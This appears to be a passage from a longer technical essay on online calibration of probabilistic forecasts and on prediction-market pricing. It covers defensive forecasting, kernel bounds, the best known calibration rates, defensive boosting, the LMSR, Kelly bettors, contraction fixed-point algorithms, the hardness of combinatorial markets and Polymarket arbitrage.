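A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 80%, and so on. Let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p and m(p) the number of those days on which it rained. The calibration error after T days is

Σ_p |m(p) − p·n(p)|

If the forecaster says 30% on 100 days and it rains on 36 of them, those days contribute 6 to the error. A trader who buys one share of rain on every day with price p makes m(p) − p·n(p) in total, and one who sells makes the negative of that. The calibration error is therefore the total profit of someone who chooses in hindsight whether to buy or sell at each price. Guaranteeing an error proportional to T is of little use, so the aim is an error that grows more slowly than T.

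Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, another says 50% every day, and both are calibrated.

### Why a predictable forecaster fails

In 1985, David Oakes and Philip Dawid each showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. In Dawid's example, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then misses by at least 1/2, and all the misses at a given forecast go in the same direction, so they never cancel and the total error after T days is at least T/2. The whole sequence can be written down in advance, because anyone who knows the rule can compute its forecasts.

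This is the problem from the first section, where a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, except that it now recurs every day. Smoothing the trader's order removes the problem here too, but only for a weaker form of calibration.

The other solution, from Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), is to draw each forecast at random. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past draws, but must choose each day's outcome before seeing that day's draw. Against any such adversary, the forecaster's expected total calibration error over T days is of order T^(2/3). Ignoring the constant factor, that is 10,000 over a million days, or 0.01 per day.

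### One merged trader

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gave a much simpler method that needs no random draws. Each day, the forecaster adds up the orders of all the traders it wants to defend against to get their combined order S(p) at each price p. Each trader's order must change continuously with the price. As in the single-event proof in the first section, the forecaster announces a price at which S(p) is zero, if there is one. Otherwise, it announces 1 if S is always positive and 0 if S is always negative.

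If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the merged trader's profit is S(p)(y − p). It is never positive:

| Merged order | Forecast | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero at some price p | p | 0 | 0 |
| Positive at every price | 1 | 0 | −S(1), a loss |
| Negative at every price | 0 | S(0), a loss | 0 |

For example, suppose one trader orders 0.7 − p shares and another orders 2(0.4 − p). Then S(p) = 1.5 − 3p, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the forecaster neither gains nor loses, whatever the outcome.

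Vovk and colleagues also derived traders from the laws of probability. Many of these laws have a proof that constructs a betting strategy that makes a lot of money if the law fails. A forecaster who stops that strategy from making money therefore makes the law hold, whatever the outcomes.

Suppose a trader starts with $1 and each day buys ε shares for every dollar it has, where ε is at most 1/2. After n days its capital is the product of the factors 1 + ε(y_i − p_i). If it rained much more often than the forecasts implied, this product would be large. Since the forecaster keeps the trader's capital at $1 or less, the average of y_i − p_i can't exceed ε.

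This trader is too easy to defeat because it buys at every price, so the forecaster can just say 100% every day. Adding a second trader who always sells doesn't help much. The tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that the resulting forecaster repeats the previous day's outcome. Over T days, its average forecast is within 1/T of the actual frequency of rain, but its daily forecasts aren't useful for planning.

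To make calibrated forecasts, the forecaster must defend against traders whose bets depend on the price. Each trader has a window, a continuous function I(p) that is 1 at some price, such as 0.3, and falls to zero a short distance away. The trader multiplies its order by I(p), so it bets only when the forecast is near 0.3, and it makes a lot of money if rain on those days is much more or less common than forecast. Defending against traders whose windows cover the interval from 0 to 1 makes the forecasts calibrated at the resolution of the windows.

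As in the first section, limiting each trader's losses bounds the others' profits. These traders never stake more than half their capital, so if 100 of them start with a cent each, none can ever have more than a dollar.

On Dawid's sequence, these forecasts approach 50%, sometimes a little below and sometimes a little above. The ordinary calibration error is still at least T/2. But a trader with a continuous window can't distinguish sharply between 49.999% and 50.001%, and it rains on about half of all the days with forecasts this close to 50%.

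### What one forecast costs

The forecaster can find a zero of S by bisection, starting with the interval from 0 to 1. It evaluates S at the midpoint. If the merged trader buys there, the price is too low and the forecaster discards the lower half; otherwise it discards the upper half. Each step halves the interval, so ten steps, the number Vovk and colleagues used in their experiments, reduce its width to 1/1024. If S is positive everywhere, the search converges to 1.

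Each probe runs every trader's strategy once, so ten probes take 1,000 evaluations with 100 traders and 2,000 with 200. Testing every multiple of 1/1024 would take over 100,000 evaluations with 100 traders. The number of evaluations is proportional to the number of traders. Greater precision takes little extra computation, since ten more probes make the price about a thousand times more accurate.

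Steep traders cost little extra, because doubling the slope adds only about one probe.

All this depends on having a single price. The sign of the trader's order at one price then shows which half of the remaining interval contains a price at which the trader would order nothing. When a forecaster prices many events jointly, the sign of one order no longer rules out half of the possibilities.

### Infinitely many traders at once

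Even a linear cost is too much for an infinite list of traders, one for every possible window. Vovk and colleagues avoid simulating them individually. Suppose trader j, with window I_j, keeps a record of past errors inside its window,

E_j = Σ_i I_j(p_i)(y_i − p_i)

and orders I_j(p)E_j shares at price p. It buys if it has rained too often on days with similar forecasts and sells if it has rained too rarely. (This is what the traders described above do, up to a common factor, when their stakes are tiny.) If we add up the orders and group the terms by day instead of by trader, we get

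S(p) = Σ_i K(p, p_i)(y_i − p_i), where K(p, q) = Σ_j I_j(p)I_j(q)

The function K, called a kernel, measures how similar two prices are. With infinitely many windows, the sum that defines K becomes an integral, which often has a simple formula. For bell-shaped windows of width σ centred at every price, K(p, q) is approximately proportional to exp(−(p − q)²/(4σ²)). The forecaster needs only this formula and a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes.

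Vovk and colleagues tried this kernel with σ = 0.01 on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began and rose again during the ones, but paused on the way up around 0.5, the frequency of ones in the first 1,000 bits.

### The square-root bound

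How large can the traders' records get? On each day, E_j changes by I_j(p)(y − p), where p is the day's forecast. Let ‖E‖² be the sum of the squares of all the E_j. Expanding the squares gives

new ‖E‖² = old ‖E‖² + 2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)²K(p, p)

The middle term is twice the merged trader's profit, which the forecaster has made zero or negative. The last term is at most K(p, p). If K(p, p) never exceeds c², then ‖E‖² grows by at most c² a day, so after T days

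‖E‖ ≤ c√T

The records of infinitely many traders together therefore grow no faster than the square root of time.

Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* halves this bound. Because y is either 0 or 1, (y − p)² equals p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p). The forecaster adds ½K(p, p)(1 − 2p) to S(p) and applies to this sum the rule that keeps the merged trader from gaining. Each round then adds at most p(1 − p)K(p, p) to ‖E‖². This is at most c²/4, so ‖E‖ is at most (c/2)√T. Vovk also proves that an adversary can force ‖E‖² to be at least the sum of the p(1 − p)K(p, p) terms, so no forecaster can do better in general.

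These bounds lead to a guarantee about *smooth calibration error*. This is the largest value of Σ_t f(p_t)(y_t − p_t) for any function f with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. It is the profit, looking back, of the best trader whose order changes only gradually with the price. The tutorial by Perdomo and Recht uses a kernel that covers all such functions at once:

K(p, q) = ½ min(p, q)² + ½ min(1 − p, 1 − q)² + 5/6

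Here c² is 4/3. Each f corresponds to a weighted combination of the records in E, and the vector of weights has length at most √2. With Vovk's version of S, the smooth calibration error is then at most √2 × (c/2)√T, or about 0.82√T, which is about 816 after a million days.

The order √T is the best possible. Ji and Gu proved this in November 2026, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*. Fair coin flips aren't enough to force an error this large, because a forecaster can cancel past errors by moving its forecasts slightly away from 50%. Ji and Gu's adversary therefore tilts the coin in the direction of the accumulated error. If it has rained more than forecast, the adversary makes rain more likely, so a forecaster trying to cancel the error has to forecast above a probability that is already above 50%. Any forecaster, even one that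 randomizes, has an expected smooth calibration error of at least (9/155)√T, which is about 58 after a million days.

The computation in the kernel method grows with the number of past days rather than the number of traders. On day t, each probe evaluates the kernel t − 1 times. Ten probes on day 1,000 take about 10,000 evaluations, and all 1,000 days together take about five million. S may also become steeper as it gains terms, in which case the forecaster needs about log₂ t extra probes, or 20 on day one million. Perdomo and Recht point out that with a finite number d of windows, the forecaster can keep running totals instead, so a probe takes about d steps on any day.

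### From smooth to ordinary calibration

Random rounding makes these forecasts calibrated in the ordinary sense. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal steps and give each grid price n/N a tent-shaped window, which is 1 at that price and falls linearly to 0 at its neighbours. Between grid points, only two windows are nonzero, and their values add up to 1. The merged order S therefore interpolates linearly between the records E_0, E_1, ..., E_N. To find a zero, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring records with opposite signs, which takes about seven look-ups for N = 100, and interpolates between them.

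It then announces one of the two neighbouring grid prices at random, with probabilities equal to the heights of their windows. With N = 100, a forecast of 0.334 becomes 0.33 with probability 0.6 and 0.34 with probability 0.4. An adversary that must fix the outcome before this draw can't carry out Dawid's plan, because it doesn't know which side of 50% the announced price will fall on.

Perdomo and Recht use this kind of rounding to bound the error at each grid price separately. With the tent-shaped windows we can also bound the sum over all grid prices, which is the calibration error. It has three sources:

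- The squares of the N + 1 records add up to at most T, so their absolute values add up to at most √((N + 1)T).
- The luck of the draws adds at most the same amount again, on average.
- Rounding moves each forecast by less than 1/N, which adds at most T/N.

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the other two errors. The best balance is at N ≈ T^(1/3), where all three are of order T^(2/3), the rate Foster and Vohra achieved. For a million days and N = 100, the total error is about 30,000, or 0.03 per day. If we keep the grid fixed and don't count the rounding error, the remaining error per day shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that this rate is tight in general.

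### The best known rates

For more than two decades nobody improved on the T^(2/3) upper bound. The lower bound also stayed at √T, which comes from fair coin flips, until Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised it in 2021. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues then improved both bounds in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), but didn't work out how far below 2/3 their new exponent was. The best explicit exponent is in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026).

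| Bound on the expected calibration error | Order | Value at T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower, from coin flips | T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| Lower, Qiao and Valiant | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | T^0.662942288 | 9,500 |
| Upper, Foster and Vohra | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

Constant factors could easily cancel a gain of 5% after a million days. The new upper bounds matter because they show that the true exponent is less than 2/3. It lies somewhere between 0.544 and 0.663.

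The results on both sides of the table use a game played on a row of empty cells. On each turn, the first player points at an empty cell. The second player may then erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right, and must put a plus or a minus in it. The first player wants many signs left in the row at the end, and the second wants few.

Each cell stands for a small range of forecasts. A plus marks a forecast that has been too low so far. If the next event has a lower probability than that forecast, the forecaster can repeat the forecast, which is now too high, and cancel some of the old error, so a plus to the right of the new cell can be removed. Dagan and colleagues proved that any strategy that leaves at most about n^(1−ε) signs after n rounds on n cells gives a calibration exponent below 2/3, and they found such a strategy. Dai and Fishelson simplified it and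 lost less in converting it back to forecasts.

Both proofs first assume that the forecaster can see the true probability of the next outcome. They then use the minimax theorem of game theory to conclude that some random strategy does equally well without seeing it. Like Brouwer's theorem, this shows that a solution exists without giving a practical way to compute it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) gives an algorithm that replaces the true probability with an estimate and corrects for the resulting errors. Its running time is of order T^(7/2) log T, which is polynomial but slow. A million days would take around 10^21 steps even without the logarithm, or about 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. The simple forecaster with a grid of 100 prices needs only a few steps a day.

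### Defensive boosting

A forecaster usually has some information about each day, such as the air pressure, and wants to use it well. *Boosting* is a family of methods for combining many simple prediction rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. Existing online versions typically train about 100 copies of a learning algorithm and combine their predictions. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses one copy and a defensive forecaster.

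Noarov and Roth's forecaster faces two traders. One bets on the predictions of a learning algorithm that looks for simple rules which correlate with the forecaster's past errors. The other bets that the forecasts are too extreme, or not extreme enough. The method shifts weight towards whichever trader has been doing better. The merged order is a linear function of the price, so a single division finds the price at which it is zero, without bisection. Noarov and Roth use the second trader's test instead of full calibration because they want errors of order √T, which the lower bound of T^0.54389 rules out for calibration.

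The *weak-to-strong* guarantee assumes that simple rules are always of some use. Give each day a weight between 0 and 1. The assumption is that whenever the average weight is at least ρ, some rule has an edge of at least γ on the weighted days. For yes-or-no rules, an edge of 0.1 means being wrong on at most 45% of the total weight. Then the average of |y − p|, which is the error rate of someone who guesses "yes" with probability p, is at most

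max(ρ, 4A²/(γ²T), B/(γT))

where A and B depend on the learning algorithm. Getting the error down to ε takes on the order of 1/(γ²ε) days. For an edge of 0.1 and an error of 1%, that is 10,000 days times a factor that depends on the learner.

The proof weights each day by the size of the forecaster's error, |y − p|. Since the traders couldn't profit, no simple rule correlates much with the errors y − p, so no simple rule has much of an edge under these weights. By assumption, after enough days this can happen only if the average weight, which is exactly the error rate, is below ρ. If the error rate stays high, the same weights show on which days the simple rules were of no use.

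Even when the assumption fails, the Brier score, the average of (y − p)², exceeds that of the best weighted combination of simple rules by at most an amount of order 1/√T, provided the combination's weights have bounded total size.

Noarov and Roth tested defensive boosting on an artificial stream of 3,000 rounds with 200 rules, constructed so that combining the right rules gives perfect answers. Its error rate, averaged over 20 runs, was 0.26%. Three weak-to-strong methods, each using 100 learners, had error rates between 0.41% and 0.68%. Online gradient boosting, which competes with weighted combinations of rules, had an error rate of 3.31%, and a single learner without boosting had 18.29%. Gradient boosting did best on a stream designed to favour it, with a Brier score of 0.1933, compared with 0.1965 for defensive boosting and 0.2467 or worse for the weak-to-strong methods.

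They also ran it on four public datasets in their recorded order, with settings fixed in advance. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Dataset | One learner, no boosting | Best 100-learner method | All four ensembles combined (400 learners) | Defensive boosting (1 learner) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing | 0.0845 | 0.0791 | 0.0790 | 0.0800 |
| Electricity prices | 0.1957 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 | 0.0772 |
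| Flight delays | 0.2190 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 |
| Office occupancy | 0.0396 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 | 0.0071 |

Defensive boosting did clearly better on two datasets, equally well on one and slightly worse on the other. But one of the ensembles made fewer classification errors on the electricity data. The 100-learner methods took 20 to 66 times as long per round, mostly because they ran 100 learners instead of one, though the exact ratio depends on the implementation.

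## Prediction markets and the traders for whom pricing is easy, from 2003

A defensive forecaster must know every trader's rule before it sets a price, but the operator of a public betting market has to quote prices without knowing any of those rules. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, gave operators a formula for doing so, now called the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

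### A price that moves with every trade

Suppose exactly one of N outcomes will happen, and let q_i be the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold. The market maker tracks a single number, the cost

C(q) = b ln(e^(q_1/b) + ... + e^(q_N/b))

where b is a positive constant. A trader whose order changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a tiny purchase of outcome i is the rate at which C grows with q_i:

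p_i = e^(q_i/b) / Σ_k e^(q_k/b)

These prices are positive and always add up to 1.

In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100, both prices start at 50 cents and C starts at 100 ln 2, or $69.31. A trader who buys 50 shares of "yes" raises C by $28.09 and pays that amount, about 56 cents a share. The purchase raises the price of "yes" to 62 cents. If the event happens, the market maker pays out $50 and loses $21.91 overall; otherwise it keeps the $28.09.

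The price formula can be rewritten as q_i − C(q) = b ln p_i, so if outcome i happens, a trader who moved its price from p_i to p_i′ makes b ln(p_i′/p_i). If a second trader then moves the price again, their combined profit is what one trader would have made from the whole move. A group therefore costs the market maker no more than an individual, as Hanson notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The price starts at 1/N and can't go above 1, so the traders together make, and the market maker loses, at most b ln N. This is the starting value of C, which *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes as both the initial subsidy and the maximum eventual cost.

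No step requires finding a fixed point. Each fraction of a share costs slightly more than the one before, so a trader who places a large order pays for its effect on the price. The market maker therefore doesn't have to work out any order in advance and only has to update q.

In exchange, its loss is no longer kept within a tiny tolerance and can reach b ln N. Lowering b reduces this maximum loss but makes the market less useful, because traders can't bet much before the price moves. With b = 10 the subsidy is only $6.93, but the same order for 50 shares would cost $43.14 and push the price from 50 cents to 99 cents. With d yes-or-no events there are 2^d outcomes, but the bound is b × d × ln 2, which grows only in proportion to d.

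### Kelly bettors

Some traders are easy to price against even at a single posted price. A Kelly bettor chooses its stake to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. If it has m dollars and thinks the event has probability r, then at price p it orders

s(p) = m(r − p) / (p(1 − p))

shares. Set the sum of such orders to zero, and the common denominator drops out. What remains is p = Σ m_i r_i / Σ m_i, the average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by their wealth. The market maker needs one addition per bettor and no search.

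*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) showed that this wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs also learns in the best possible way. If one bettor has $60 and thinks an event has an 80% chance, and another has $40 and thinks it has a 30% chance, the price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. At that price, the first bettor buys 50 shares from the second.

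| | First bettor | Second bettor | Next price, if beliefs stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the event | $60 | $40 | 0.60 |
| If it happens | $80 | $20 | 0.70 |
| If it doesn't | $30 | $70 | 0.45 |

When the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by r/p. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis in the same way, with wealth as the prior and belief as the likelihood. Someone who was 60% sure that the first bettor had the right model would now be 80% sure.

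The same multiplication limits how badly the market can do. A bettor who starts with a share f of all the money cannot end up with more than all of it, so the product of the probabilities the market gave to the actual outcomes is at least f times that bettor's product. In logarithms, the market's regret, meaning how far it falls behind the best single bettor in hindsight, is at most ln(1/f). With 100 equally rich bettors, this limit is about 4.6, regardless of the number of events.

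Many gamblers bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that such a bettor acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the bettor's own and the market's. The price is still a weighted average, but more cautious bettors have smaller weights. If the first bettor above stakes half, that bettor counts as having $30 instead of $60, and the price falls to about 0.51. In the researchers' simulations with a fixed true probability, the price converged to the true frequency when everyone bet the full Kelly amount, but followed a frequency weighted toward recent events when they bet a fraction of it.

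All this assumes that bettors' beliefs stay fixed while the market maker looks for the price. If a bettor takes the price as evidence of what others know, then r_i depends on p, so p appears on both sides of the formula and the market maker must again find a fixed point. Bisection will find it for one event, but for many events the difficulty depends on how the orders respond to the prices.

### Demand that falls as prices rise

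A search like bisection works for any number of prices if demand is *monotone*, which roughly means that people buy less of what has become more expensive. Formally, demand is monotone if, for any two price lists, the change in each event's price times the change in the order for that event, summed over all events, is never positive.

Let p* be unexploitable, and suppose the market maker tries p and sees the order s(p). Since p* leaves the trader no gain in any world, s(p*) · (p − p*) is at most zero. Monotone demand then gives

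s(p) · (p* − p) ≥ 0

So p* lies on the side of p towards which the order points, and the market maker can discard everything on the other side.

The two-event trader from the first section, who orders 1/2 − b of A and a − 1/2 of B, meets the condition because its two terms always cancel. Cutting works much better on this trader than repeated nudging did. At (0.6, 0.5), the trader orders nothing of A and buys B, which rules out every b below 0.5. The centre of the remaining region is (0.5, 0.75), where the trader sells A, which rules out every a above 0.5. At the next centre, (0.25, 0.75), it sells equal amounts of both, which rules out a + b > 1. After three trials, an eighth of the square remains, and the answer (1/2, 1/2) is at a corner of that region.

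In many dimensions the exact centre of a region is expensive to compute. The ellipsoid method, a standard tool of convex optimisation, instead encloses the region in a stretched ball and shrinks that. For 20 prices, at most about 8,400 steps shrink a ball around the whole cube to the volume of one with radius 0.0001, while brute force at one-cent accuracy had 10^40 candidates. (A small pull towards the middle of the cube, added to the order, makes sure that a little ball around the answer survives every cut until some trial lands close to it.)

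Monotone demand is common among sensible traders. It holds for anyone who weighs a concave benefit from holding shares against their cost, and for a Kelly bettor facing a single event. A sum of monotone demands is also monotone, so pricing against a million such traders is no harder than pricing against one, apart from the work of simulating them. Trend-followers don't have monotone demand, because they buy more of whatever has gone up.

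The case of monotone demand also covers part of the fixed-point problem. If a function f never increases the straight-line distance between two points, then a trader who orders f(p) − p has monotone demand. For these functions, Huang, Khachiyan and Sikorski gave an ellipsoid algorithm in 1999 that needs on the order of d log(1/ε) evaluations of f, according to *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026).

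### Contraction maps

Another family of traders comes from measuring the distance between two price lists by the largest difference in any one price, known as the max norm. A map is a contraction if it multiplies every distance by at most 1 − γ, and nonexpansive if it never increases a distance. If a trader's order for each event falls with that event's own price at least as fast as it responds to all the other prices combined, then adding a small multiple of the order to the prices is a nonexpansive map.

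Neither family contains the other. The two-event trader fails the new condition because its order for each share doesn't depend on that share's price. A trader who orders b − a shares of A and (0.5 − b)/10 of B meets the new condition, but its demand isn't monotone, because the sum in the definition of monotone demand is positive when a rises by 0.05 and b by 0.10.

Applying a contraction repeatedly, the method in Stefan Banach's 1922 proof, takes on the order of (1/γ) log(1/ε) rounds to get close to the fixed point. That is too many in the most studied application, a family of two-player games of chance, because γ can be exponentially small. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2024), in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries*, gave an algorithm that needs on the order of d² log(1/ε) evaluations, regardless of γ. They later reduced this to d log(1/ε), which for 20 prices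 and ε = 0.001 is about 200, ignoring constants. The exponential bound of 1989 holds for functions that stretch distances by a factor barely above 1, so the number of evaluations needed changes from polynomial to exponential at a factor of 1.

Each evaluation of f rules out a good part of the cube. Suppose f raises price i at the point a. Then the fixed point x* cannot be lower than a in price i if that is the price in which they differ most. If it were lower by D, f(a) would be within (1 − γ)D of x* in price i and therefore below a, but f raised that price. With two prices, the diagonals through a divide the square into four triangles, and each evaluation eliminates two of them. With d prices, it eliminates d of 2d pyramids.

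The algorithm must choose the point a so that the eliminated pyramids hold a substantial share of the remaining candidates. Chen, Li and Yannakakis used Brouwer's theorem to prove that such a point always exists. The algorithm had to find it by brute force, which could take up to (1/ε)^d steps between one trial and the next, so it could still need a lot of computation even though it used few trials.

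That gap closed in 2026, in several steps:

| Method | Running time (up to constants in the exponent) |
| --- | --- |
| Shellman and Sikorski, 2003 | log(1/ε)^d |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher, April 2026 | log(1/ε)^(√d log d) |
| Soleymani and Farina, October 2026 | log(1/ε)^(log² d) |
| Lu and colleagues, November 2026 | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |

The first improvement came from splitting up the prices. The two-event trader showed that in general one can't set some prices first and the others afterwards. But *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) proves that the searches can be nested for nonexpansive maps. An outer search proposes values for one group of prices, and an inner search solves for the rest each time. To keep the inner answers from jumping between proposals, each must stay within a box determined by the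 earlier ones. The number of trials in the outer search multiplies the number in the inner search. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (Feodorov and Haslebacher, 2026) uses this theorem to reach an exponent of about √d, by splitting the prices into √d groups of √d.

Soleymani and Farina keep a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, they move one face per price inward by an eighth of the cube's width, so 52 rounds shrink the width a thousandfold. To learn which faces are safe to move, they solve two problems with half as many prices. The answers are reliable only very close to a face, so Soleymani and Farina strengthen them with boosting, the technique from the previous section.

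*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the polynomial algorithm. Its construction, adapted from OpenAI's November 2026 algorithm for linear programming, is itself a market. A large pool of experts, each with some wealth, guesses coordinates of the hidden fixed point and buys accordingly. The algorithm sets prices that minimise the wealth-weighted sum of the experts' utilities, which is a convex problem because their demand is monotone. It then evaluates f at a test point and pays or charges each expert according to the direction in which f moves that point. At those prices the experts' total wealth can't rise, whichever direction that is. If the search kept failing, the experts with correct guesses would get richer until they had more than the total, so the search must eventually succeed.

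This makes the problem feasible by the usual definition, but not yet in practice, because the bound on the number of probes grows like d^60. For ten prices the bound is 10^60, while brute force has only 10^20 candidates to check. Even if we ignore the constants, brute force needs fewer steps until there are about 50 prices. Still, the theoretical question had been open for decades, and there has also been progress on the games that motivated it. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in stochastic games with perfect information among the month's results.

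Chen, Li and Yannakakis proved in 2024 that, for nonexpansive maps, no algorithm can guarantee to get within 1/4 of an exact fixed point in any bounded expected number of trials, even with only two prices. This limit does not affect a market maker, which needs only a weak approximation.

### What it costs to keep linked events consistent

So far, prices have been hard to compute because traders' orders are not known in advance. Prices can also be hard to compute when events are logically linked. This affects even the LMSR, whose prices follow from a formula, because the formula has one term per outcome. A knockout tournament with 64 teams has 63 games and therefore 2^63 outcomes, about 9 × 10^18.

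An operator could instead run a separate market for each question. Suppose that "reaches the final" trades at 0.50 and "wins the title" at 0.55, each in its own LMSR with b = 100. The champion must have reached the final, so the second price should not be higher than the first. A trader can buy about ten shares of the first and sell about ten of the second, which moves both prices to 0.525. This earns 25 cents whatever happens and another $10 if the team loses the final. The subsidies still cap the operator's losses, but some of the money now goes to traders who correct inconsistent prices without adding any information about basketball. Garrabrant and colleagues' market maker avoids this difficulty in its daily search by counting contradictory assignments as worlds.

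Pricing all the outcomes together is hard in the worst case. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard for bets on rankings and for bets on combinations of yes-or-no events, even when the rules allow only very simple bets. A fast method for a #P-hard problem could also quickly count the solutions of any logical formula, which is at least as hard as telling whether it has any. In some of these markets, matching willing buyers with willing sellers takes polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from computing the market maker's prices.

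Pricing bets can require counting the worlds that satisfy a list of clauses, even if every clause has the form "A or B". Suppose traders have bought (d + 2) b ln 2 shares of each clause on the list. In the sum that defines C, each clause that a world fails multiplies its term by 2^−(d+2). With d events there are only 2^d worlds, so the failing worlds together add at most a quarter of what one satisfying world adds, and the number of satisfying worlds can be calculated from C. For example, with three events, b = 100 and the clauses "A or B" and "B or C", traders will have paid $647.41. Solving for the number of worlds gives 5.06, and five worlds do satisfy both clauses. Finding one such world is easy, because making every event true satisfies every clause, but counting them is #P-hard in general.

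Changing the pricing formula doesn't necessarily make prices easier to compute. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider class of market makers that set prices to keep their own utility constant.

Operators have found several partial solutions. One is to assume that most events depend directly on only a few others, and to store the probabilities as a network of these links, called a Bayes net. The logarithmic rule suits this well because a trader's profit in any outcome depends only on how the price of that outcome changed. A bet on A that is called off if B is false must pay zero in every outcome where B is false, so it leaves the prices of those outcomes unchanged, and therefore the probability of B too. Hanson proved in 2007 that only the logarithmic rule has this property. According to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*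 (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013), a market called DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013 with about 100 claims on foreign affairs at a time and some 300 users a month. Its successor, SciCast, was to have about 1,000 claims.

Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock proposed a compromise in 2012, in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*. Their market maker starts with separate small markets and looks for prices that contradict each other, such as a higher price for winning the title than for reaching the final. When it finds a contradiction, it carries out the arbitrage itself, which corrects the prices and keeps traders from taking the profit. It doesn't look for every possible contradiction, so some remain. They tested it on survey data with hundreds of thousands of predictions about the 2008 US presidential election.

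Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, removed all the arbitrage. The consistent price lists are the weighted averages of the possible worlds, and they form a convex shape with too many corners to list. The market maker needs the consistent list closest to its current prices, where distance is defined using the cost function. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds this list step by step. Each step finds the possible world in which a certain bundle of shares would pay most, then moves the prices part of the way towards that world. Finding that world means solving an integer program, a type of problem that can take exponential time but that commercial solvers often handle quickly.

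They ran this on bets from the 2010 US college basketball tournament, with all 2^63 outcomes, and got more accurate prices with a manageable amount of computation. It was the first arbitrage-free market of that size to be built and measured. A tournament bracket has a very regular structure, so the solver might not work as well on bets with less orderly links.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large betting site that runs on a blockchain, has no central market maker to keep its prices consistent. Traders post their own offers, and these sometimes allow a Dutch book, such as buying one share in every candidate in an election for a total of 97 cents.

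Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues searched the site's trading history for such cases in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025). Within a single market, they checked whether the prices of all the outcomes added up to $1. Across markets, they had to work out which questions were logically linked. A naive comparison of two markets with n and m outcomes checks 2^(n+m) combinations, or about a million if each market has ten outcomes. So they compared only markets with similar topics and dates, and had experts check the links they found.

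Traders took an estimated $40 million in arbitrage profits. Nearly all of it came from prices within a single market that didn't add up to $1. Traders can find these opportunities by adding the prices, so the hard part is trading before somebody else does. Inconsistencies between linked markets yielded very little, perhaps because they are rare or because few traders look for them. The estimate also leaves out gaps that nobody traded on, some of which aren't worth exploiting. For example, buying a complete set of outcomes for 98 cents a year before the market settles earns about 2%, and a savings account may well earn more.

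## Forecasting many events at once: the hardness results of 2004 to 2012

A forecaster who gives the chance of rain in one city can find each day's price by bisection. Bisection doesn't work for forecasting twenty cities jointly, and finding prices that deny a merged trader any profit that day is PPAD-hard in general. Calibration concerns long-run averages, but papers from 2004, 2007 and 2012 showed that a forecaster whose forecasts anyone can predict still can't skip the daily search by posting roughly right prices and letting the errors cancel over time.

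### Weak calibration

No deterministic forecaster can achieve ordinary calibration, however much computing time it has, so asking about its computational cost requires a weaker standard. Kakade and Foster (2004), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, proposed one called weak calibration. Suppose exactly one of several outcomes happens each day. The forecast p_t is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and X_t is a list with a 1 for the actual outcome and a 0 for every other. A test w gives each possible forecast a weight between 0 and 1, and this weight may change only gradually as the forecast changes. The error on the test after T days is

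μ_T(w) = (1/T) Σ_t w(p_t)(X_t − p_t)

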